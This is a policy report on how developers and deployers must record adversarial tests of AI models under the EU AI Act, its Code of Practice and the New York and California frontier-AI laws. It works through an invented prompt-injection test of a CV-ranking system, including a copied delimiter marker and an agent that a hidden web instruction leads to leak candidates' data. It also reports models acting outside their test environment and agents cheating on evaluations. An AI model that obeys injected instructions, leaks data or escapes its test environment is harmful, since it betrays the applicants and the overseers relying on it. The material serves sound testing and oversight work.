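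A developer can demonstrate reproducibility by having a third party repeat the evaluation, or by securely giving the AI Office enough of the data, code, methods and details of the computing environment. It can also rely on peer review or on publicly available tools. Because these are alternatives, the Code doesn't oblige every developer to hand over its test code. But a developer that hasn't kept the code will find reproducibility hard to show, so this definition is the closest thing in the Code to a duty to keep the working materials of a test. The reproducibility requirement doesn't apply to the lighter evaluations that developers run at intervals during a model's life, because those need not meet Appendix 3.

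Appendix 3.3 requires evaluations to assess how well safeguards work "under adversarial pressure", for example against jailbreaking (prompts that get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse) or fine-tuning attacks (retraining the model so that it no longer refuses). The developer must consider whether anyone has already bypassed a safeguard and how likely the safeguard is to weaken in future. The depth of testing depends on how much the developer's case relies on the safeguard. For example, a developer that argues a model is safe only because a filter blocks questions about pathogens should try hard to defeat that filter.

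Under Appendix 3.5, independent external evaluators must normally test the model as well. The developer can skip this if the model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already passed a full assessment, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified. The developer may not store or analyse the inputs and outputs of the external tests without the evaluators' express permission. Otherwise, it could use the questions to prepare its next model, and the test would then measure very little.

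The rule also means that the evaluator may hold the only complete record of an external test. The developer has to keep its own documentation for ten years, but the Code doesn't require evaluators to do the same, and some are small organisations that may not exist by then. A developer could address this by making retention a term of its contract with the evaluator or by asking a third party to hold the data, but the Code doesn't require either step.

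### How long developers must keep the records

The periods differ by type of record. The first, third and last three rows below come from the safety and security chapter. The second comes from the transparency chapter, which A&O Shearman's *EU Artificial Intelligence Office publishes the final version of the GPAI Code* summarises ("GPAI" means general-purpose AI).

| Record | Minimum period |
|---|---|
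| Detailed descriptions of evaluations, results and safeguards (Measure 10.1) | 10 years after the model goes on the market |
| General documentation of the model, including earlier versions | 10 years after the model's release |
| Information about serious incidents (Measure 9.4) | 5 years from the date of the document or the incident, whichever is later |
| Key decisions and the reasons for choosing a method (Measure 10.1) | None stated |
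| Raw inputs and outputs of the developer's own evaluations | None stated |
| Data held by external evaluators | None stated |

Incident records are kept for the shorter period but need more detail. Measure 9.2 requires the developer to trace the cause, including the inputs, the outputs that led to the harm and any safeguard that failed. If the incident seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure, the first report is due two days after the developer learns that its model was involved. The deadline is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm, including breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights.

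*欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had acted outside their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. For an event like this, the description of the evaluation would fall under the ten-year rule and the incident information under the five-year rule. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. This suggests that the reporting system was not yet giving the EU early warning, though OpenAI, which has signed the Code, may still have met the five-day deadline, since a company can publish first and still report in time.

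### Are descriptions enough?

The Code relies on descriptions and samples because, under its recital (c), the level of detail in documentation should be proportionate to the systemic risk. Article 56 of the Act sets the same aim for documentation under codes of practice. Smaller companies can give less detail in the Model Report. Measure 10.1 also lets developers keep information about their processes and key decisions in different parts of the company and compile it only when the AI Office asks.

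There is a good case for accepting descriptions and samples instead of full logs. One evaluation of a model that works through long tasks can produce thousands of pages of text, and nobody at the AI Office could read all of it for every model. Some logs contain working attack code or dangerous biological advice, so each extra copy increases the risk of theft. A well-written description can also be more useful than files that open only in obsolete software. If a description looks doubtful, the AI Office can ask for more samples.

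The AI Office can obtain only what still exists. The Code's provision for further samples arguably implies that developers must keep the raw outputs, but it doesn't explicitly require this or set a retention period. A developer that deletes them a year after launch can rerun the evaluation on a stored copy of the model, but the new outputs can't show what staff saw when they approved the release. A truthful description can also leave out the worst result. The Code's "all results" rule should prevent this for relevant results, but the developer makes the first judgement about which results are relevant.

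The Code lets developers compile information later, which is also hard to reconcile with its own warning in recital (j) about scattered incident information. Developers do, however, have to "keep track of" their key decisions.

Proportionality seems a good reason to limit what developers send to the AI Office, but a weaker reason to limit what they keep. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls the power to request documents the foundation of enforcement, because the AI Office can't judge compliance without reliable information. Requiring developers to store raw outputs securely for a fixed time, and to send them only on request, would preserve most of the benefits of the current approach.

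### Who has signed, and what applies to everyone else

The Code is voluntary, but Articles 53 and 55 are binding. In September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 signatories of the full Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. A company can sign without having a model with systemic risk, as many of the smaller signatories probably did. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Neither Meta nor the Chinese developer DeepSeek was on the list.

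The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. Signatories can therefore expect less paperwork and more legal certainty than companies that choose another method. Following the Code is still not conclusive proof of compliance, as the Code itself states.

Meta refused to sign the Code. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, wrote that the Code creates legal uncertainties and contains measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching*. Kaplan has a point about the detail of the record-keeping measures, since Annex XI doesn't mention five random samples, changelogs or six-monthly updates. But the Act does require developers to document adversarial testing, so there has to be some standard for how much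 detail is enough.

A developer that doesn't sign the Code has to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. It could, for example, keep fewer samples than the Code requires, or keep complete logs and write shorter descriptions. The Act doesn't define "adequate", so the Commission will probably compare those means with the Code. The developer would then have some freedom over the form of its records but would have to explain more to the Commission.

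These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to request documents, evaluate models and fine developers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). Models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to a European Commission FAQ that predates the 2026 amendments.

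The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers in the EU, reports that developers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about Article 55 (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). He describes the earlier supervision as very cooperative.

### What reaches the company that builds on the model

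Before choosing a model, the software company may want to know how often the model obeys an order hidden in a document. The AI developer may have tested this, but the company has no clear right to see the result.

The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists the minimum information that the developer must pass on. It covers the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, release date, architecture, licence, input formats and maximum input length, along with the technical means needed to build it into a product. The annex also requires information about the data used for training, testing and validation, such as its type and origin. It doesn't require test results or mention adversarial testing.

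The Code follows the same division. ETO AGORA's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* shows that the transparency chapter covers Annex XII and the first section of Annex XI, which applies to all general-purpose models. It leaves the second section, which contains the evaluation results, to Measure 10.1 of the safety and security chapter, and developers prepare that documentation for the AI Office. In practice, access looks like this:

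| Information about the rented model | AI Office | Software company |
|---|---|---|
| Input formats, acceptable uses, origin of test data | On request | The developer must make it available |
| Evaluation methods and results | In the Model Report | A public summary, if there is one |
| Random samples of inputs and outputs | In the Model Report | Only if the developer agrees |
| External evaluators' reports | In the Model Report, if confidentiality allows | Only if someone publishes or shares them |
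| Changelog for a new version of the report | With each update | Only if the developer publishes or shares it |

The software company can argue for more information. Annex XII sets a minimum, and Article 53 also requires the information to give companies a good understanding of the model's "capabilities and limitations" and enable them to comply with the Act. A tendency to obey white text is a limitation, and the company needs to know about it to meet Article 15. The developer can reply that Article 53 protects trade secrets, and that a detailed list of successful attacks would help attackers. A reasonable compromise would be to share the success rates and general types of attack but withhold the exact wording.

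The public summary may not help much. Measure 10.2 requires developers to publish one only if and insofar as this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, so it will probably cover bioweapons in more detail than CV screening. Developers can also remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

Even the full Model Report might not answer the company's question. A jailbreaking test usually measures whether a user can make the model do something forbidden, while the white-text test measures whether the model treats text in an applicant's CV as instructions. A model could do well on the first and badly on the second, so the software company has to run its 100 rounds whatever the developer tells it. But it can't find out on its own whether the developer knew about the weakness, which repairs the developer tried, or whether an earlier version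 did better. The written agreement under Article 25 is the obvious place to ask for this information, although a small company may have little bargaining power against a large AI developer.

If the company retrains the model to ignore hidden orders, it could in principle become a model provider with its own Article 53 duties. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that this happens only in exceptional cases, so an ordinary adjustment for CVs should not make the company a provider. If the company uses a free and open-source model without systemic risk, Article 53 exempts the developer from giving the company even the Annex XII information.

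A national authority investigating the hiring system may be able to see more than the company that sells it, because Article 53 lets national authorities request the model's technical documentation. The company can complain through a reporting channel that the AI Office has opened for companies that build on general-purpose models. Gao writes that the channel covers failures to comply with Articles 53 to 55, including inadequate technical documentation. A complaint could lead the AI Office to examine the developer's test results, but the Act's confidentiality rules would apply to anything it obtained, so the company might never learn how often the model followed hidden instructions.

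## What do laws outside the EU require developers to keep?

California and New York both have laws on the most capable AI models, and neither requires developers to keep full records of their tests. New York enacted such a requirement in December 2025 but repealed it three months later. From 1 January 2027, large developers there will have to publish summaries of their risk assessments, as they already must in California. They will have to keep only what they redact from the published version, for five years.

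These laws don't apply to the company that sells the CV-ranking system. Companies that only build on other developers' models fall outside the New York law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The laws cover the AI developer that rents out the language model if it trained the model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. But the summaries they require only address catastrophic risks, meaning death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. White text in a CV is very unlikely to cause harm on that scale.

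### The duty New York signed in 2025

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) on 19 December 2025. It applied to any company that had trained at least one frontier model (roughly, one at the leading edge) and had spent more than $100 million in total on computing power to train such models. The full text is in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025). Before deploying a model, the developer had to record the specific tests and results used in its assessments, in "sufficient detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure". It had to keep these records while the model was deployed and for five years afterwards.

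In the earlier example, a model helped with a cyberattack in 20 of 2,000 attempts. Recording only the 1% success rate would not have satisfied this clause. To repeat the test, another team would also need the tasks, the prompts, the model's version and settings, the tools it could use, and the rule for counting an attempt as a success. The EU's Annex XI also requires a detailed description, but doesn't specify that another team should be able to repeat the test from it.

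The clause had gaps, however. It required enough detail to repeat the procedure, so a developer could arguably have deleted the 2,000 transcripts and kept only the instructions and results. It covered only assessments required by the act or by the developer's own written safety protocol, which left out attacks that engineers tried on their own initiative. Developers had to record the information only "as and when reasonably possible". They also didn't have to keep a copy of the model, so once a model had been retired, an outsider might have been unable to repeat the tests even with complete instructions.

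New York's retention period was roughly comparable to the EU's ten years from release. A developer that withdrew its model after three years would have kept the records for eight years in total. For a model in use for more than five years, New York's period would have been longer than the EU's.

The act was much weaker on access. The attorney general could see the developer's safety protocol on request, but the act gave nobody an equivalent right to see the test records, even though it used "third parties" to define how detailed those records had to be. The attorney general could still have sued a developer that kept no records, for up to $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for later ones.

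### A clause from a vetoed California bill

New York's drafters almost certainly took the clause from California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) has nearly identical wording, including "as and when reasonably possible" and the extra five years. The main difference is that SB 1047 tied the records to one compulsory assessment of whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm such as a mass-casualty attack.

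The clause made more sense in SB 1047, because someone would have had a reason to read the records. From 2026, each developer would have had to hire an independent auditor every year and give the auditor access to unredacted material as needed. The attorney general could have obtained the full audit report on request. The developer's chief technology officer, or someone more senior, would also have had to sign a yearly statement of compliance describing the testing behind it.

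MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that New York's bill originally required outside auditors too, but legislators removed them in an earlier amendment. After that change, developers still had to write records for third parties, but no third party was required to read them.

When Newsom vetoed the bill, he warned of a "false sense of security" because it targeted only large and expensive models, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). This stated reason has little to do with records. It supports covering more developers, and it applies about as well to SB 53, the law on large developers that Newsom signed a year later.

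### How New York dropped the clause

A New York governor can agree to sign a bill on condition that the legislature promptly amends it. Berman and Oberfield (2025) write in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* that Hochul does this regularly. She first proposed replacing the RAISE Act's whole text with wording almost identical to SB 53's, according to City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025).

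The amendment followed that model closely. New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026) repeals and replaces the 2025 article. Both the Senate bill and the matching Assembly bill, New York State Assembly's *A. 9449*, remove the replication clause and any general duty to record tests.

Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The original act was due to take effect on 19 March, the ninetieth day after it became law. On a literal count, the replication clause may have been in force for eight days before the amendment moved the start to 2027, though probably no developer reorganised its files in that time.

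### The reasons each side gave

The replication clause hardly featured in the public arguments, which were mostly about the act as a whole. In her approval message, which Davis Wright Tremaine quote, Hochul wrote that the bill "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". This criticism is only partly convincing when applied to the replication clause. People could argue over what counts as "sufficient detail", but whether another team could repeat a test is a more specific standard than "summaries", the word used in the version that replaced it.

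*Opposing Assembly Bill A. 6453 / S. 6953 (RAISE Act)* (2025), a May 2025 letter from the industry group Chamber of Progress and eight other signatories, contains the objection most relevant to test records. The signatories argued that consumers might be less protected if developers spent too much time on compliance checklists and "fixed documentation criteria" that technical progress could make obsolete. Their letter addressed an earlier version of the bill that still included audits. A month later, AI Alliance (2025), which represents open-source developers, complained of "layers of busy work" without clear standards.

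One of these letters calls the paperwork too rigid and the other calls it too vague. The complaint about rigidity seems weak against the replication clause, which prescribed no format. The complaint about busy work is stronger, because writing up a test so that an outsider can repeat it takes time, and the act didn't arrange for anyone outside to repeat it.

In *Veto request for New York Senate Bill S6953B* (Hedger, 2025), the trade association NetChoice argued that making developers describe how they reduce the risk of critical harm compels speech, contrary to the First Amendment. It also objected to a patchwork of state laws. The speech argument is stronger against published statements than against records that stay in a company's files, but the amendment removed the record-keeping requirement and left the publication requirement in place.

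Supporters defended the original act mainly by comparing it with other safety rules. Encode replied to critics that makers of cars, drugs and airplanes also have to assess risks, and that the act covered only a narrow set of very severe risks. In Transformer's *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom*, Assembly Member Alex Bores, one of the sponsors, similarly pointed to New York's data security law, under which the attorney general has won settlements and lawsuits against companies that did not meet its requirements.

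After the deal, both sponsors treated the signing as a victory. They had won a 72-hour deadline for reporting serious incidents, compared with 15 days in California, and a new state office to oversee developers. City & State New York lists two major losses: a threshold based on computing costs and a ban on releasing unsafe models. Test records aren't on that list, and no one seems to have fought publicly to keep the clause on them. The clause most likely disappeared because Hochul chose California's law as her template, and that law has no such clause.

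### What the final New York act requires

From 1 January 2027, all developers must publish a short transparency report when they release a frontier model, with basic facts such as the release date and intended uses. Only "large frontier developers", those that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year including their affiliates' revenue, must also report on testing. They must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved.

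The revenue threshold leaves out some developers that the original act would have covered. City & State New York cites companies with billions in venture capital but little revenue, and companies in countries such as China, where developers generally earn less. Such a company could release one of the world's most capable models in New York without publishing any test results.

The act's only explicit retention duty covers information that developers redact from their published documents. They may redact to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must explain each redaction as far as they safely can and keep the unredacted information for five years. The act doesn't state when the five years begin.

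In the cyberattack example, the developer might publish the 1% success rate and black out a sentence that names the type of attack. It would have to keep that sentence, but it could delete the prompts, the scoring rule and all 2,000 transcripts the next day. If it blacked out nothing, it would not have to keep anything.

Even this small duty to keep unredacted information is hard to enforce. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the amendment cut the maximum penalties to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Senate Bill 8828 applies these penalties when a large developer fails to publish or submit a required document, makes a false or misleading statement, fails to report an incident, or breaks its own safety framework. It doesn't list failing to keep unredacted information as a violation. The attorney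 general could argue that a redacted document is not "compliant" if the original no longer exists, but this argument seems weak.

Large developers must also send the new office, part of the state's Department of Financial Services, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of a model, which may begin long before the public can use it. The summaries are due every three months unless the office agrees to another schedule, and Davis Wright Tremaine advises developers to consider asking for a less frequent one. The public can't obtain these summaries through records requests, though the office may share them with other government bodies.

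Because of the word "any," the act requires a summary of existing assessments but doesn't clearly require a new assessment each quarter. Gluck writes in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* that it is unclear how much testing is enough, because neither state's law explicitly requires specific tests.

Developers may still have to keep more records than the retention clause requires. Each large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. If a developer promises in its framework to keep complete test logs for ten years, deleting them early becomes a punishable violation, though it can leave that promise out. The ban on misleading statements gives developers another reason to keep evidence, because the act excuses statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. A developer accused of publishing a misleading summary would find that harder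 to show without the results it summarised.

The new office could also ask for more. It can adopt rules to implement the act and consider "additional reporting or publication requirements", which would cover fuller summaries. A rule that restored the replication clause would be more open to legal challenge, because keeping records is neither reporting nor publication, and a developer could point out that the legislature had just repealed the same duty.

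### How California's SB 53 differs

New York's and California's laws on test records are nearly the same. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires the same published summaries from large developers and the same five-year retention of redacted information. It also requires them to send summaries on internal use to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Developers in California can choose a different reasonable schedule for these summaries by notifying the office in writing, but in New York, the state's office has to agree to the schedule.

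New York's wording is slightly stricter than California's. New York requires a developer's framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" risks, while California requires it to describe how the developer "approaches" them. Gluck thinks the change of verb may make no practical difference.

California's SB 53 prohibits developers from retaliating against employees who work on the most serious risks and report a suspected violation to the attorney general. New York lacks this protection, which could matter a good deal for test evidence because the people who ran the tests are the most likely to know if a published summary omits bad results. They could report the omission even if the company had lawfully deleted the files, although they would then have much less to show an investigator.

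An earlier version of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators dropped the requirement to address opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The same round of changes raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million.

### Federal moves against the state laws

A 2023 executive order by President Biden required developers of the most powerful AI models to report the results of their red-team tests to the US government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

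The Trump administration has since tried to limit state AI laws. An executive order of 11 December 2025 directs federal agencies to challenge state laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard". The methods include Department of Justice lawsuits and cuts to federal broadband funding, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order. In 2026, the administration published a policy framework that called for federal law to override state AI laws, including those on AI development.

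The order does not itself cancel either state's law. Berman and Oberfield say it is unclear whether the lawsuits could succeed, while Davis Wright Tremaine says the New York and California laws could be "prime targets". Some companies want fewer differences between states. Tech:NYC (2025), a New York industry group, welcomed the alignment with California as a step towards clearer expectations "in the absence of federal action".

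### The American laws compared

| Law | Who is covered | What the developer must keep | In what detail | For how long | Who may see it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training costs, and of some adapted versions | Tests and results from the required risk assessment | Enough for third parties to repeat the procedure | While the model is available, plus five years | The yearly auditor, as needed for the audit |
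| New York RAISE Act, as signed in December 2025 | Developers that have spent over $100 million on computing power to train frontier models | Tests and results from required assessments | Enough for third parties to repeat the procedure | While the model is deployed, plus five years | No express right for anyone; the attorney general could see the safety protocol |
| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; test summaries only from those with revenue above $500 million | Information blacked out of published documents | Whatever the unredacted document contained | Five years | The public sees the redacted version; no express right to the rest |
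| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Same thresholds as the final New York act | Information blacked out of published documents | Whatever the unredacted document contained | Five years | The public sees the redacted version; the transparency rules give no right to the rest |

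## What should the record of an adversarial test contain?

None of the laws described so far lists the fields a test record must contain. New York's repealed clause came closest by requiring enough detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure. That is a sensible minimum, but an inspector also needs to judge how hard the testers tried, whether the results support the company's claims, and how the company responded to the results.

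*Assessing High-Risk Systems* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) maps the AI Act's requirements to concrete checks. Its check for red teaming is only to examine "whether adversarial testing is conducted to uncover vulnerabilities", so a company could pass with an afternoon's work and a one-line note.

### A record for the CV-ranking system

Suppose, again with invented figures, that the software company retests its CV-ranking system in June 2028 with outside testers and a stricter pass mark. The filter for invisible text and the markers around each CV are still in place, so the testers write 40 hostile texts that an applicant could add in small but visible print. They try each text in ten rounds, for a total of 400 attempts. As in the first test, the system ranks ten equally good CVs twice without the text and once with it, and a rise of at least three places counts as a success.

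Twelve attempts succeed, or 3%. The engineers make a repair, the testers make 300 more attempts, and none succeeds. A full record would look roughly like this:

| Field | Entry | Question it lets an inspector answer |
|---|---|---|
| System version and configuration | Version 2.1, the exact version and settings of the rented model, the full instructions to the model | Is this the system that applicants faced in June 2028? |
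| Safeguards switched on | Filter for invisible text, markers around each CV | Does the result describe the real product? |
| Threat tested | An applicant adds text to their own CV to gain a higher place | Which attacks did the company leave out? |
| Testers' access, skill and time | Two specialists in prompt injection, five days each, who could read the company's instructions to the model | Could an ordinary applicant do this, and could a determined one do more? |
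| Pass criterion | Dated the day before the first attempt: 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of attempts succeed | Did the company choose the pass mark after seeing the results? |
| Every attempt | 400 numbered attempts, including the 388 failures, each linked to its text | How hard did the testers try, and do the successes form a pattern? |
| Raw inputs and outputs | The 40 texts, the CVs, their order in each round, all 1,200 rankings | Would someone else score the attempts the same way? |
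| Scoring method and error rate | A script counts places gained. Between the two rankings without hostile text, the CV rose three places by chance in 1 round of 400 | How many of the 12 successes could be chance? |
| Result | 12 of 400, or 3% (95% confidence interval roughly 2% to 5%), a fail | Does the conclusion follow from the data? |
| Repair | A new random marker for every CV and a filter for sentences addressed to the ranking system, with the code change and the reasons | Did the engineers fix the cause or only block the exact wording? |
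| Retest | Version 2.2, 300 attempts with the 6 texts that had worked and 24 new ones, no successes, a pass. Of 200 honest CVs, one lost a sentence | Did the repair work, and whom did it harm? |
| Signature | Name, role and date | Who can explain the decision and answer for it? |

The field for the testers' access is easy to underrate, but readers need it to judge whether an attack could happen outside the test. In this test, seven of the 12 successes came from a single text. It began with a copy of the company's end marker, so the model took the words after it as instructions from the company. The testers knew the marker because they had read the company's instructions. A manager might say that no real applicant could have known it, and an inspector might reply that a former employee would, or that the model might reveal it if asked.

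The safeguards field matters for a similar reason. If the testers had also run some attempts with the filters off, the company would know how much of its protection depends on the filters. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) recommends testing models both with and without safeguards, because a test without them simulates an attacker who has bypassed them.

### What 12 in 400 and 0 in 300 mean

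The true success rate can be above zero even when a retest has no successes. If the rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no success in 300 independent attempts would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Any higher rate would make that result even less likely, so the 95% upper bound is about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives approximately the same bound. With no successes, the company needed at least 299 attempts to meet its pass criterion, and a single success among the 300 would have meant failure.

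An attack that succeeds 1% of the time is still a risk because attackers can try more than once. At a true success rate of 1%, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once. Few applicants send 100 CVs, but the chance of at least one success is the same if 100 applicants try once each. To reduce that chance to about 10%, the company would need a true rate of 0.1%, and it would take about 3,000 attempts without a success to demonstrate that rate.

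This calculation assumes that tries are independent, so each has the same 1% chance whatever happened on the others. Real attackers' tries are not independent, because attackers change a text that failed and copy one that worked or post it online. Suppose that one hostile text in 100 always works and the other 99 never do. The average success rate is still 1%, but an applicant who sends the same randomly chosen text 100 times has only a 1% chance of ever succeeding, while one who writes a new text each time has about a 63% chance. Once someone posts the working text on a forum, everyone who copies it succeeds on the first try.

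Real models show a similar spread. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, put 100 harmful requests to two versions of Llama 2, 49 times under each of 49 settings. The average success rate for a single try stayed around 20% under most settings, so it would not have shown on its own that the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 tries rose as the settings made the model's output more random. That share rose because more requests went from having practically no chance of success to having a small one.

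The record also has to state what counts as one attempt. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a published comparison in which one attack method scored 89% and another 31%. The first method picked the most promising of 392 outputs for each request, while the second had only one output per request. If each output has a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 will succeed 98% of the time. The CV company could use the choice of count to make its system look safer. Six of its 40 texts worked at least once, which is a success rate of 15%, but it could report 3% by counting every try separately.

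Counting by text also makes the clean retest weaker evidence. Its 300 attempts used only 30 texts, ten times each. If each text tends to work either always or never, repeating it adds little information, and the effective sample size is closer to 30 than 300. No successes among 30 texts gives an upper bound of about 10% on the share of such texts that would work.

### When the scoring is wrong

The company's scoring rule counts a success only when a CV rises by at least three places, which is impossible for a CV that starts in the top three. With ten equally good CVs, a given CV should start there in about three rounds out of ten. The text with the copied marker was used in ten rounds and succeeded in all seven where the CV started below the top three.

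Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for this kind of error. The rate a test can be expected to measure is:

measured rate = (share of real successes that the scorer catches × true rate) + (share of failures that the scorer wrongly counts as successes × (1 − true rate))

If the scorer catches only 70% of real successes and raises almost no false alarms, recording no successes in 300 attempts supports an upper bound of about 1.4% on the real success rate, so the company has missed its own pass mark. It needs about 430 attempts with no recorded successes, or a scoring rule that misses fewer real ones.

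A second person checking the script wouldn't have found this, because they would have applied the same rule. An inspector with the raw rankings can find it by dropping every round in which the CV started in the top three, which leaves about 210 rounds, and redoing the calculation. The formula also explains why using the same scorer for two systems can produce an unfair comparison. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems have the same true rate of 50% and the scorer is 80% accurate on both, but the measured rates are 46% and 60% because the scorer makes different kinds of mistakes on each.

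### What "12 problems found and fixed" leaves out

If the company kept only the sentence "12 problems found and fixed", the record would not be a lie, but it would not show whether the 12 successes came from 12 attempts or 40,000. It would also count each successful attempt as a separate problem, although a single flaw caused seven of them and chance may account for another. "Fixed" might mean that the engineers corrected the cause, or only that they blocked six exact wordings, so that an applicant could get around the block by changing a comma.

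The loss gets worse with time. An inspector in 2029 couldn't tell from that sentence whether the company knew about the copied-marker trick, which version was vulnerable, or whether anyone tested the repair. When the AI developer replaces the model, the company's own engineers will have to write 40 new texts because nobody kept the old ones, and the next test will probably have the same blind spot in its scoring.

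### Scripts, people, break-ins and agents

The fields in the table suit a scripted test. Other kinds of test need different details.

**Automated tests** make it easy to keep everything, and the main danger is that the company later exports only selected results. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes a platform that stores a trace of every attack, with the attacking prompt, the response, the score, the timing and the model's identity. The platform then turns these traces into "findings", each of which covers one vulnerability and contains a severity rating, the best attacking prompt, the response and a link to the full conversation. Findings are convenient for engineers, but a company that keeps them and deletes the traces loses its record of failed attempts and can no longer calculate the success rate. If another AI model writes the attacks, the record also needs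 to include that model's version, its instructions and the rule for when it stops, because a program that stops at the first success can't measure how often an attack works.

The record for **human red teams** should include the testers' instructions, because people tend to find what they are asked to look for. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) reviewed 228 works on red teaming, 38 of them about manual testing, and found that practice on publishing instructions varies widely. Some works publish the full text, some withhold it to prevent misuse, and some mention red teaming without describing the instructions. Withholding instructions from the public can be reasonable, but a company has little excuse for leaving them out of its own file. A tester may also spend an hour persuading a model to comply, so the record should state whether that hour counts as one attempt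 or thirty.

**Penetration tests** rarely produce a meaningful success rate. If a tester gets into the database of applications once, that reveals a weakness, however many other attempts failed. Chouldechova and colleagues accept that red teaming can also serve as an "existence proof" without measuring anything. The record should describe each step the tester took, with times, accounts and tools, and list what the tester reached and left behind. It should also include the rules of engagement, the agreement on what the testers may attack and how. If the contract put the live database off limits, an inspector has to know that it was not tested. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) argues that AI red teams should learn from this tradition, since they often lack explicit accountability mechanisms.

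**Tests of agents**, AI systems that carry out many steps on their own, need a record of the steps as well as the outcome. Suppose the company adds an agent that opens the links in a CV and emails candidates. An instruction hidden on an applicant's portfolio page could make the agent email other candidates' details to a stranger and then return a fair ranking. A test that checks only the ranking would record a pass despite the leak.

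Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues argue in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) that evaluators should log everything the agent received, every step it took, and its final output, along with what the grader saw, the grading rules and the grader's decision. For example, by reading logs from τ-Bench Airline, a widely used test of customer service agents, they found errors or ambiguities in 25 of its 50 tasks. Removing those tasks raised the average score of 13 models from 20.8% to 40.0%. They also found that, of two models with about the same score, one was about four times as likely as the other to let a pushy customer talk it into breaking the airline's policy.

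### Transcripts that nobody can read in full

An agent can take thousands of actions and generate millions of words or word fragments in one run. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, concluded that it couldn't have people read every transcript to look for cheating. It used AI reviewers instead and gave them a list of known ways to cheat on each test.

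If an AI model reviews the transcripts, its review is part of the test and needs a separate entry in the record. The entry should include the model and its version, its instructions, everything it flagged, and how often it agreed with human reviewers. Kirgis and colleagues recommend checking the model's labels against human ones, preferably on transcripts that were not used to write the instructions. The purpose of the review determines which mistakes matter most. When the aim is to find a rare and harmful action, such as deleting a database, false alarms are easy to handle because a person can check the few flagged cases, so the model should err towards flagging too much.

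One objection is that somebody must then evaluate the reviewer. Kirgis and colleagues reply that looking for a particular behaviour in a transcript is much easier than acting coherently over thousands of steps. That seems right for most tests, but it is less reassuring for prompt injection, because the transcript contains the hostile text, which might steer the reviewer as well as the agent. The company would be wise to have people read a random sample of the transcripts the reviewer did not flag.

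Summaries help readers find their way around the transcripts but don't replace them. *Transect* (2026) presents a tool that turns logs of long agent runs into readable reports. The tool needs the original transcripts to regenerate a report with excerpts, so a company that deletes them to save space can no longer show where an excerpt came from.

### Reporting standards and log formats

Standards for published reports and formats for raw logs solve different halves of the problem, and no single one covers the whole table above.

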